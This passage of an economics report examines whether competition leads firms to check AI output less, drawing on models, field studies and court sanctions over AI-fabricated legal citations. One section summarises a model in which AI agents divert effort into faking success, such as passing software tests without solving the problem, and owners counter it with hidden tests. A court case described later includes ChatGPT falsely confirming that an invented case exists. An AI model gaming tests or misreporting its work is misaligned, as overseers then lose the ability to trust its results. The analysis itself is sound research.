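| None | 23.8 | 21.3 | No |
| One | 16.3 | 17.8 | Yes |
| Four | 8.8 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Five | 7.7 | 7.3 | No |

The firm also does good work with two or three rivals, but only narrowly. If it values next period's profit at 90% of this period's, it does good work with any number of rivals from zero to 36. Patience matters more here than the number of competitors, so an investigator who counts firms without asking how long they expect to keep their clients could easily misjudge whether competition lowers or raises checking.

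Unlike Hörner, Bar-Isaac assumes that customers infer nothing about quality from how much a firm sells or what it charges. Because of this assumption, enough rivals always destroy the incentive for good work in Bar-Isaac's model. Margins may survive competition where clients distrust low prices.

Rivals can also change p, the chance that an error is traced to the firm that made it. When a client moves to another firm, the new firm reads the old file and may have reasons to report what it finds. If this raises p from 30% to 65%, the check is worth almost $31 to the original firm, which will pay for it even if it has no future margin to lose. But if a client spreads one transaction across several firms, p falls because it may be impossible to tell which of them made the mistake.

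### Racing to finish first

Even a firm with healthy margins may skip a check if waiting for the result means losing the job. Suppose two mortgage brokers prepare the same borrower's file, and the first to finish earns a $3,000 commission. Checking the figures with the borrower's bank and employer costs almost nothing but takes a day. Each broker wins half the time if both check or both skip, but if only one skips, that broker always wins.

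Call x the expected loss on a winning file that the broker didn't check. It is the sum of e × d × p × L over all the items in the file. For example, fourteen items worth $42.75 each, as in the market with a few rivals, make x about $600. Each broker can then expect to earn:

| x | Both check | Both skip | The only one to skip | The only one to check | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $1,500 | $1,200 | $2,400 | $0 | Both skip |
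| $2,000 | $1,500 | $500 | $1,000 | $0 | Either both check or both skip |
| $3,500 | $1,500 | −$250 | −$500 | $0 | Both check |

At $600, each broker earns more by skipping the check, whatever the other does. If the rival checks, skipping earns $2,400 instead of $1,500, and if the rival skips, it earns $1,200 instead of nothing. Both therefore skip, though each would earn $300 more if both checked. A lone broker would check, since it would not lose the commission by delaying, so in this case competition causes the skipping.

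If x is between $1,500 and $3,000, each broker does best by copying the other. At $2,000, a broker whose rival checks earns more by checking too, but a broker whose rival skips earns nothing by checking alone. Of two markets with the same firms, prices and penalties, one could therefore settle into checking and the other into skipping. If a temporary push got both brokers checking, they might continue after it ended. Above $3,000, a broker loses money on an unchecked file even when the file wins, so only checking is stable.

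The first rival weakens checking more than any later one. With two brokers, checking becomes stable once x reaches $1,500. The threshold rises to $2,400 with five brokers and $2,700 with ten, because each broker's share of the market when all of them check shrinks, while the gain from skipping the check stays the same. A direct cost also makes checking harder to sustain. If each check costs $200 whether or not the broker wins, the threshold for two brokers rises to $1,700.

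The race has much less effect if checking rarely changes who wins. Suppose a broker who skips the check wins only 55% of the time against one who checks. At x = $600, skipping against a rival who checks now earns $1,320, less than the $1,500 from checking, and checking is also better against a rival who skips. How often checking changes the winner depends on how long it takes compared with the rest of the job. If staff need four days to assemble a file, an hour of checking will seldom decide the race, but it usually will if AI assembles the file in ten minutes. Faster drafting can therefore discourage checking even when the drafts are just as accurate, while faster checking tools can encourage it.

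Shahanaghi adds the firm's own belief about whether the unconfirmed information is true. Suppose the first outlet to publish a story gets the whole audience, worth $3,000, and publishing a false story costs $4,000. With no rivals, the outlet waits for confirmation, since the penalty exceeds the prize. With one rival, it sometimes publishes without confirmation if it thinks the story is more than 40% likely to be true. With four rivals, the threshold falls to about 29%. When a story seems likely to be true, publishing it seems safer, and waiting seems riskier because a rival will probably confirm it soon.

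Early on, an additional rival makes each outlet more likely to publish a story without confirming it. Later, the rival's silence suggests the story is false, which makes the others more careful. A published report instead makes the other outlets more confident, and they may rush to copy it without confirming it. Brokers might react the same way if they learned that another firm had already accepted a client's documents.

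In Shahanaghi's model, readers discount hasty reports, so an outlet gains credibility by waiting, which partly offsets the pressure to rush. A flat $3,000 commission doesn't reward waiting, because the broker earns the same whether the file took an hour or a week. The newsroom model may therefore understate how much competition reduces checking in a market where the paying party takes every file at face value.

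### Clients who look for the most lenient firm

The discussion so far has assumed that clients want accurate work. A company that issues bonds, however, pays a credit rating agency to assess their risk and prefers a favourable rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an issuer that sees each proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it and publish it. Some investors understand how this works, while others take published ratings at face value. In the model, two agencies often serve the market less well than one, even though two honest ratings could give investors more information.

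The main reason is that the issuer can shop around. Suppose each agency is honest but wrongly gives a bad bond a good rating 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a bad bond has a 20% chance of at least one good rating with one agency, 36% with two and 67% with five. The issuer publishes only the good ratings. Published ratings therefore become less reliable as agencies are added, even if each is as careful as before, and an investigator who measured only the effort inside each firm would miss the decline.

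Shopping also makes honesty expensive. Suppose a broker finds that a borrower has overstated their income, and the borrower responds by taking the file to someone less careful. The broker then loses the margin on the job, m, so a check pays only if

c < e × d × (p × L − m).

With L at $15,000 and m at $3,000, a check that was worth $42.75 to the firm is worth $14.25. But L should be lower in such a market, because a client who benefits from errors will not leave over one. If L is just the $5,000 penalty, the check is worth −$14.25, so the firm would be better off not checking even if the check were free, since it loses more by finding an error than by missing it. With no rivals, the borrower might have to accept a smaller loan based on the true income, and the broker would keep most of the fee.

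But competition doesn't clearly make individual agencies less honest. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a lone agency gains more from inflating a rating than one of two competitors does, though it probably also has more future business to lose. Agencies can inflate ratings in either case, particularly in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer bad bonds default.

An earlier paper by the same authors found that competition between banks that both sell and recommend financial products unambiguously reduced overselling, because the banks used honest advice to set themselves apart. Rating agencies have less need to set themselves apart, since an issuer may buy ratings from both competitors. The prediction that clients will seek out the most lenient firm therefore applies best where the client gains from the error, can secretly reject an unwelcome answer, and needs to satisfy people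 who don't ask how many firms the client approached.

### Checking knowledge that rivals can use

Competition also divides a market into smaller firms, which can leave each with too few citations to justify a checking tool with a large fixed cost. The $60,000 tool, for example, saves a firm $7.50 per citation. In a market with 40,000 citations a year, a single firm saves $300,000 and buys it. Four equal firms save $75,000 each, so all four buy it, at a combined cost of $240,000. Ten equal firms save only $30,000 each, so none buys it.

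Firms large enough to profit from paying for a checking tool may still not pay if they can copy one that another firm bought. Suppose the $60,000 pays for a public list of fabricated citations instead of private software. Each of the four firms would gain $15,000 by paying for the list alone, but $75,000 if another firm paid. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, and the list may never appear.

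Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms toward releasing AI work unchecked, because the firm keeps the gains while others share the risk. They argue that verification infrastructure and the reliable records that checks depend on should be treated as a public good.

A vendor can solve part of this problem by selling the tool to all ten firms for $7,500 each, which covers the $60,000 cost and leaves each firm $22,500 ahead. This works for a citation database because the vendor can lock out firms that don't pay. It works less well for a warning that a particular client submits forged payslips, because a firm that pays can easily tell those that haven't. The firm that caught the forger may also prefer to withhold the warning and let a rival take the loss.

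### A case for market discipline

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) reaches a more favourable result for markets. In this model, firms produce output with human workers and AI agents. Each agent splits its computing capacity between useful work and "diversion", Pinter's term for activity that only appears useful, such as passing a software test without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the apparent achievement, and the firm's owner cannot directly control the split.

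Falling wages limit how much capacity agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, the supply of useful AI work falls, which makes workers less productive. Firms then want fewer workers at the current wage, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to do more of it. Diversion continues, but at a lower level than if wages stayed fixed.

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make apparent success harder to fake. More verification reduces diversion, but owners can buy too much of it. Each owner chooses how much to buy assuming that wages will stay the same. When all owners buy more, useful production expands, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns, so each owner gains less from verification than expected. If diversion harms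 nobody outside the firm, total welfare would be higher with slightly less verification than owners choose.

The result changes if diversion also increases the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. An owner who buys verification then also protects other firms, but has no reason to count that benefit. Lower risk also makes useful work more rewarding for everyone's agents, because profits are more likely to survive. These benefits may not outweigh the wage effect, so adding verification could still lower welfare. But Pinter finds that shifting a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare. Owners may therefore have too much AI for the amount of checking they do, even where adding checking alone would not help.

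These findings depend on several assumptions. The supply of workers is fixed, workers and AI make each other more productive, and each firm is too small to affect wages. The agent also has to care about profit, or a change in wages would not influence it. The order of decisions may matter too. When Pinter has owners hire workers before the agents choose what to do, the wage effect no longer distorts investment in AI capacity, though the effects of economy-wide risk remain.

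For intermediaries, the most important assumption in Pinter's model is who bears the loss. Without economy-wide risk, diversion in the model reduces the output of the firm that owns the AI. In the citation example, most of the harm falls outside the firm. Pinter's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that firms check too little for mistakes whose losses they bear themselves, such as an AI tool wasting a broker's own time. It is a much weaker reason to doubt this when others bear the loss, as when a lender relies on a false income figure.

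Competition for staff could still limit checking by making it more expensive. If every law firm hires reviewers at once and the cost of a check rises from $30 to $45, the firm with a few rivals stops checking, because a check is worth only $42.75 to it. A rule that requires more checking everywhere could therefore cost more than an estimate based on one firm's current wage bill.

Economy-wide risk can also produce more than one stable outcome in Pinter's model. If agents expect a common loss, they have less reason to earn profits that may disappear, so they divert more and make the loss more likely. With one set of illustrative values, diversion can settle at about 3% or about 87% of AI capacity. As in the speed race between two brokers, expectations can keep a market in the worse outcome.

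To gauge which outcome is more likely, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. Their twelve central assessments each led to a single outcome, with diversion between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. This is weak evidence, as Pinter largely acknowledges, because the low diversion mostly came from the models' starting assumptions. The theoretical argument is more useful because it identifies a case where the usual presumption of under-checking fails.

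### Reading the features of a market

Most real markets combine several of these effects. The brokers in the speed race had enough future margin at stake to make checking worthwhile, but they skipped it because the delay would have lost them the job. The table shows whether each feature raises or lowers checking if nothing else changes. When features conflict, the result depends on how large their effects are in dollars.

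| Feature of the market | What competition changes | Predicted effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied clients had no alternative before rivals entered | L rises, because clients can now leave | Raises it |
| Rivals cut prices close to the cost of the next job | L falls, because future work earns little | Lowers it |
| Clients distrust low prices and can recognise bad results | Margins survive, and clients still leave after an error | Raises or preserves it |
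| Clients switch often for reasons unrelated to errors | L falls, because the firm expects less future work | Lowers it |
| A new firm examines its predecessor's work | p rises | Raises it |
| The first to finish wins, and checking takes up much of the job | Waiting for a check can lose the whole fee | Lowers it, unless the expected loss from an unchecked job is large |
| The first to finish wins, but checking takes little time | The chance of winning barely changes | Little effect |
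| The client gains from errors and can hide an unwelcome answer | Finding an error can lose the job | Lowers it, and more errors get through even at equally careful firms |
| Checking needs costly tools or knowledge that rivals can copy | Each firm gains less from paying, or waits for others to pay | Lowers it, unless a vendor can charge every user |
| Firms compete for a limited supply of reviewers | c rises | Lowers it, though not necessarily below the efficient level |

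## Testing whether competition is the cause

Suppose law firms in a large city spend three hours reviewing each AI-drafted brief, while firms in small towns with few rivals spend five. Competition might explain the gap, but so might better software, heavier caseloads or simpler cases in the city. To attribute the gap to competition, an analyst has to show that the city firms would spend longer on review if they had fewer rivals and nothing else changed.

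### Other reasons firms check less

At least five other causes can reduce checking or let more errors through, and each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms don't know how often AI is wrong | Checking rises after training or a first embarrassing error | Give some firms a measured error rate for their own files |
| Reviewers trust machines out of habit | Similar lapses occur in offices that have no rivals | Compare competing and non-competing offices that use the same tool |
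| Staff are overworked for unrelated reasons | Checking falls whenever volume jumps, with or without rivals | Follow a surge in work that began outside the market, such as a drop in interest rates |
| Clients submit more forged documents | Errors rise in facts that clients supplied, but not in text the AI wrote | Record where each error came from |
| The AI has improved | Drafts contain fewer errors before anyone reviews them | Check a sample of untouched drafts |

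Over-trust is hard to separate from weak incentives, because the same reviewer can trust the AI too much and have little reason to check it. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI, but they still admitted ignorance less often than people without AI advice. So reviewers who check more when a firm pays them to may still trust the AI too much. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also treats over-reliance on AI advice as a persistent problem, and notes that there is little research on how incentives affect the decisions people make with AI.

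Overwork poses a different problem because competition may cause it. If price cuts lead firms to hire fewer reviewers, each reviewer has more files and less time per file. An analyst who compares only firms with equal caseloads will then remove part of the effect they want to measure. It is safer to report the results with and without adjusting for caseload.

### Ways to isolate competition

The ideal experiment would assign rivals to firms at random, or stop clients from choosing their firm, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Usually the analyst has to look for a situation that resembles such an experiment.

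The simplest test is to compare firms that face different numbers of rivals. This needs data from only one period, but places with many firms also differ in their clients and work, so the analyst must compare similar jobs.

An analyst can compare how much each firm checks AI output before and after a new rival enters its market. But entrants choose their markets, and they may pick one where the existing firms already do poor work, or one where demand is booming and firms are too busy to check. The analyst should see whether checking was already falling before the entry, and should prefer entries with an outside cause, such as a change in licensing rules.

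A change in fees tests whether margins affect checking while the number of rivals stays the same. A higher fee should make intermediaries check more where clients leave over errors, but it may make them check less where clients leave over honest bad news. The analyst has to measure the effect before the higher fee attracts new firms.

Comparing competing and non-competing users of the same tool can deal with several rival explanations at once. Suppose a new drafting tool cuts review time at private law firms from six hours a brief to three, and at government legal offices from six hours to four. Better AI and over-trust presumably affect both groups, so the government offices show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of competition is

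(3 − 6) − (4 − 6) = −1 hour per brief.

This estimate is wrong if the other causes affect the two groups differently, for example because private firms use the tool for more routine cases. The estimate also does not show that the missing hour of checking was worthwhile, which depends on the errors it would have caught.

Nobody needs AI to try these methods out. In a few older markets, researchers could measure the quality of checking or careful work directly.

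### Customers who want to pass

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Drivers want to pass regardless of how much their cars emit, and those who failed a test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When a driver leaves, the garage also loses their repair business, which is worth far more than the test fee.

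In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. They compared cars of similar make, model, age and mileage in the same area. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. About 7% of cars failed, so this is roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival appeared to have about three times the average effect. Over four years, the average effect adds up to at least 39,000 extra passes.

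The best evidence of cheating comes from a rule that was looser for older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which are set again only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older cars. Each additional rival raised the older cars' pass rate by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate. Older cars fail more often anyway, which might explain a larger effect on them, but not the near absence of an effect on newer cars.

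Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Having more neighbours did not raise pass rates at these garages, which is consistent with competition being the cause elsewhere. But the estimates imply that their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, nine times the size of the effect at ordinary garages. Competition can't explain that fall, so the vehicles or garages in dense areas probably differ in ways the study did not capture, which weakens these garages as a comparison group.

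Two other patterns fit better with competition being the cause. Garages in their first year responded to rivals several times as strongly as established garages did, presumably because they had to win customers and could not cut the price. Rivals also had no measurable effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

The study also includes a rough test of fees. Near the border between the $27 and $11 fee zones, rivals affected leniency about equally on both sides, as far as the data could show. This is weak evidence that fees don't matter, because the $16 difference is tiny compared with the repair business at stake. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a Jeep that needs over $2,200 of work a year, about half of it gross profit.

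The main weakness is that garages chose their own locations, and Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively prove that competition causes leniency. They also infer leniency from pass rates, without retesting the cars. Still, it is difficult to explain by location why the results differ between older and newer cars and why there is no effect on luxury cars.

### A third rating agency

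Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of 1995 to 2006, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport.

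Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to see what happened to the two older agencies' ratings. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one firm in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine and became statistically less certain.

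Higher ratings alone don't necessarily mean worse information, since investors could learn to discount them. But ratings also became worse at separating risky firms from safe ones, which is more worrying. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch had a small share, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

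Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn tested this by predicting defaults from company accounts instead of ratings, and those predictions were no worse where Fitch was strong. Fitch grew more slowly in industries where it had started out large, so they also used its 1995 share to predict its later growth. Events after 1995 could not have influenced that prediction.

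Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. This undercuts the claim that competition inflated ratings. The separate finding on defaults could still hold, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the credit-rating evidence alone.

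Evidence on government bonds suggests that the effect of competition depends on who the rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so the older agencies did not simply copy it. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

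None of these studies measures how long analysts spent on a rating. A less accurate rating could come from less research or from good research that the agency chose to ignore. These problems need different remedies, because more review time will not help if the reviewer has a reason to overlook what they find.

### Racing to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. A public archive records each result with objective measures of how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test whether fear of being beaten to publication leads to worse work.

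They first predicted how many citations each protein would attract from facts known before the work began. Proteins near the top of this ranking were about 60% more likely to end up in a race than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished the top-ranked proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, but no adjustment captures everything that makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups published papers on only 19% of their results, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had much less reason to race. The quality of their work also fell as proteins became more important, but by only about 0.3 standard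 deviations. This decline was about 0.4 standard deviations smaller than the decline for other scientists, and that difference is the estimated effect of competition. The estimate may be too low, because the public groups probably cared somewhat about being first.

A more direct comparison is less convincing. After Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, work on proteins that more than one team was studying had almost the same quality as work on the rest. They argue that actual races are a poor measure of pressure because scientists respond to the risk of a rival, whether or not one later appears. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more rivals to estimate the effect of that risk. But the estimate implies that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations. Hill and Stein warn that such an extreme change never occurs in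 their data. The large estimate could also mean that human proteins differ in other ways that affect quality.

Hill and Stein therefore added an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told each one that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of planned quality checks. The drop was larger, between 5% and 10%, for the most substantive steps, such as repeating the main experiment. Researchers in most of the other fields that Hill and Stein surveyed answered similarly.

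Random assignment removes the problem of differences between projects, but the responses describe imaginary work, and only roughly one in ten people replied. Turnaround time is also a poor substitute for measuring checks, because respondents cut their schedules by about a third while dropping only a few of their checks.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race for priority were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. A mortgage broker who loses a race for a commission gets nothing, so brokers may face more pressure to skip checks than scientists do.

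### Where competition helped

Other studies find that competition improves conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had fewer injuries. Firms that misbehaved did worse afterward in their product markets, but the effect was significant only for those facing competition. Theory predicts this when competition lets dissatisfied customers switch to another firm.

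Bennett and colleagues also point to earlier research in which car dealers and supermarkets with more rivals kept more goods in stock, although research on other firms found the opposite. Shoppers notice an empty shelf at once, but an intermediary's clients can't reward careful checking in the same way. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because competition tends to make firms better at providing what customers want and can see, which in the emissions market was a false pass.

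### What carries over to AI output

The emissions study applies best to work where the client benefits from an error, as a driver does from a false pass or a borrower does from a loan file that overstates their income. It applies poorly to court filings, because litigants don't want filings that cite fake cases. A law firm that skips checks may save money or time, but it won't attract clients that way.

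Credit ratings resemble audits because the company being examined pays for the opinion and errors may take years to surface. The biology study is the best guide to races to finish first in which nobody wants bad work. But its measures of quality are public and objective, and an intermediary whose work is harder to judge has less to lose by rushing.

The three studies provide little evidence about price-cutting, which is one of the main worries about AI. New York fixes the price of an emissions test, Becker and Milbourn could not readily get data on rating fees, and scientists do not charge for protein structures. So even if all three findings are right, they do not show that firms drop checks when rivals undercut them.

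AI also complicates the research designs. The number of garages on a street doesn't affect a car's emissions, but a better AI model both reduces errors and makes it cheaper to start a firm, so the number of rivals may rise just as checking becomes less necessary. An analyst could easily attribute the drop in checking to competition when it was a sensible response to better software. One solution is to count the rivals each firm had before the new model arrived, then compare how checking changed afterwards at firms with many rivals and firms with few. Because a vendor can release an update to all its customers on the same day, the timing of the change is often clearer than it was for Fitch's growth.

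### The data a researcher would need

A convincing study of a market that uses AI would need at least the following.

| Data | How to collect it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | Count the firms each client could realistically use, before and after the AI tool arrived | Distant or specialised firms may not be real competitors |
| Turnaround time | Record when the firm received and delivered each job, and whether it lost work to a faster rival | Separates a speed race from price-cutting |
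| Hours of review | Use software logs that show when a reviewer opened the draft and its sources | Billed hours may include no checking |
| Errors before review | Check a random sample of untouched AI drafts | Shows whether the AI has improved |
| Errors after review | Blindly re-check a random sample of delivered work against the original records | Shows how many errors got through |
| A comparison group | Collect the same data from offices that use the same tool but don't compete for clients | Helps to rule out over-trust and unfamiliarity |

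In blind re-checking, the person looking for errors does not know which firm did the work or how many rivals it has. Otherwise, a checker who expects firms with many rivals to be careless may search their files harder. The checker also has to verify sources to avoid missing convincing forgeries.

Testing this is expensive but feasible. To distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one with conventional statistical confidence, a researcher needs to check about 2,300 citations from each group. At $30 per check, two groups would cost about $140,000. The citations should come from many firms because errors cluster within firms, and a sample from one careless office would mostly reflect that office's error rate.

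Among recent work, *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) addresses the question most directly. It places legal practice in a group of fields where verification survives because the penalty for skipping it exceeds its cost. Its evidence is that courts have sanctioned lawyers and required them to certify their use of AI, which shows that courts react to errors but not that lawyers now spend enough time looking for them.

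None of the other recent studies combines data on the number of rivals, turnaround time, hours of review and blindly re-checked errors, so none can show whether competition has changed how carefully firms check AI output. Pinter's model and Catalini and colleagues' model differ on whether firms buy too little verification, and neither comes with market data to settle the question. Lijo's AI reviewer had no competitors, and Huang and colleagues' records cover a single clinician.

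## Court filings with fabricated citations

Court records can partly substitute for the missing study, because errors in filings often come to light within weeks and judges publish orders that explain how the errors got through.

### How a fake case reaches a judge

A fabricated citation usually starts when someone asks an AI tool for authority on a legal point. The tool supplies a case name, a volume and page number, and perhaps a quotation. Up to six people can then catch the mistake: the drafter, whoever checks the citations, the supervising lawyer who signs the brief, any local counsel filing for an out-of-state lawyer, the opposing lawyer, and the judge's clerk.

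Lawyers sometimes use AI to check AI output. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells legal data, summarises 19 US matters in which courts penalised lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had invented was real, and it answered that it was. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" some briefs, then ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations were still fabricated, and the lawyer admitted filing the enhanced briefs without reading them.

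Supervisors often assume that someone else has checked a filing. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, two lawyers signed motions they had not reviewed, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to write an outline, and lawyers at a second firm used it in a brief without checking it. Local counsel may have little time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

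The opposing lawyer has the best reason to check citations, but may also be relying on AI. If neither side checks, catching an error depends on the judge and the clerk. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's unpaid fees, an out-of-state lawyer on each side used AI without verifying the results, and both sides cited cases that did not exist. The local lawyers had not reviewed the filings. According to News From The States, Judge Sharion Aycock told the parties about her concerns in December 2025, so neither side seems to have caught the other's false citations. In June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them a total of $8,000, and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years.

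Judges also miss some fabricated citations. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that judges' own orders are among the documented cases. A judge's warning about a fake decision can also spread it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts how the judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to the sanctions order. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, both added the invented decision's text with working links, then removed it a few days later.

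### What the database counts

Most figures on the problem come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

Charlotin's page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 12 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), which downloaded the underlying file. Demir gives a total of 2,203, with 1,264 from 2026. Vaquill counted the US decisions that involved a lawyer by year:

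| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, a little over twice the 2025 figure. The 2025 figure was nearly 15 times the 2024 figure, so growth has slowed a lot, although Charlotin will probably add more decisions from recent months.

Better record-keeping explains only part of the rise. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025. Demir's figures imply that the list now holds 939 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older ones since then. But eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that if people were simply getting better at finding cases, they would also have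 found many more from 2023 and 2024. Almost a year later, that argument still holds, since the US count for lawyers in 2024 is only 14. However, judges might have overlooked fakes in 2024, and later searches of their decisions would not reveal them.

Canada shows a similar rise. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found seven decisions that flagged nonexistent cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his counts come from published decisions.

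### Why the count gives no error rate

The list leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote anything, or that a judge mentioned only in passing. It also counts decisions instead of false citations. The 111 Canadian decisions collected by Macintosh Zheng contained at least 211 nonexistent cases, and in 54 of those decisions the court did not identify the citations. Collectors' counts differ even for published decisions. According to the UNC Law Library, in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

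The larger problem is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If there were 100,000 in the first nine months of 2026, the 361 decisions would amount to one for every 277 filings; if there were ten million, one for every 27,700. The number of decisions could also double while lawyers became more careful. If AI-assisted filings rose tenfold over the same period, the rate of detected errors would have fallen by 80%.

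### Who files them

Most people caught filing fabricated citations are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers, so about 60% of the cases involved people who were not competing for clients. In Canada, the self-represented share was 78%.

Among lawyers, small practices dominate. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, identified the firms behind 114 US decisions issued between June 2023 and early October 2025. Some cases involved more than one firm:

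| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

These shares would show that small firms are more careless only if small firms filed much less than 90% of comparable documents. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so part of the pattern reflects how common such practices are. Larger firms may also have staff who catch errors before filing, or opponents who point them out privately.

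Lawyers facing sanctions often tell judges that they ran out of time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) lists three such cases. Other lawyers blame staff, a mix-up between drafts or, as in *Mata*, a research subscription that did not cover the federal cases they needed. Pfefferkorn also lists heavy caseloads, illness and family care, and notes that many lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Lawyers trying to avoid punishment have a reason to choose sympathetic explanations, but in Vaquill's summaries of the 19 sanctioned matters, none blames a cheaper rival or a client who wanted the work faster.

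Several large firms were involved in such cases in 2026. In April, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, apologised for a bankruptcy filing with about three dozen errors, some of them AI fabrications. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything." A second review also failed, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (2026). Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the errors. Earlier that year, Boies Schiller had itself apologised for missing AI fabrications that a lawyer at another firm had put into a joint filing. In May, the British firm Pinsent Masons and three of its solicitors faced referral to their regulator over similar errors, according to LawFuel's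 *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026).

### How much competition can explain

Self-represented litigants provide a rough comparison group for lawyers. When Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's list in October 2025, it contained 160 US cases with self-represented litigants and 117 with lawyers or paralegals (Pfefferkorn later excluded three of the 117). A year later Vaquill counted 885 and 587. Cases therefore grew to about 5.5 times their earlier number among self-represented litigants, who have no competitors, and 5.0 times among lawyers, so there is no extra growth among lawyers for competition to explain.

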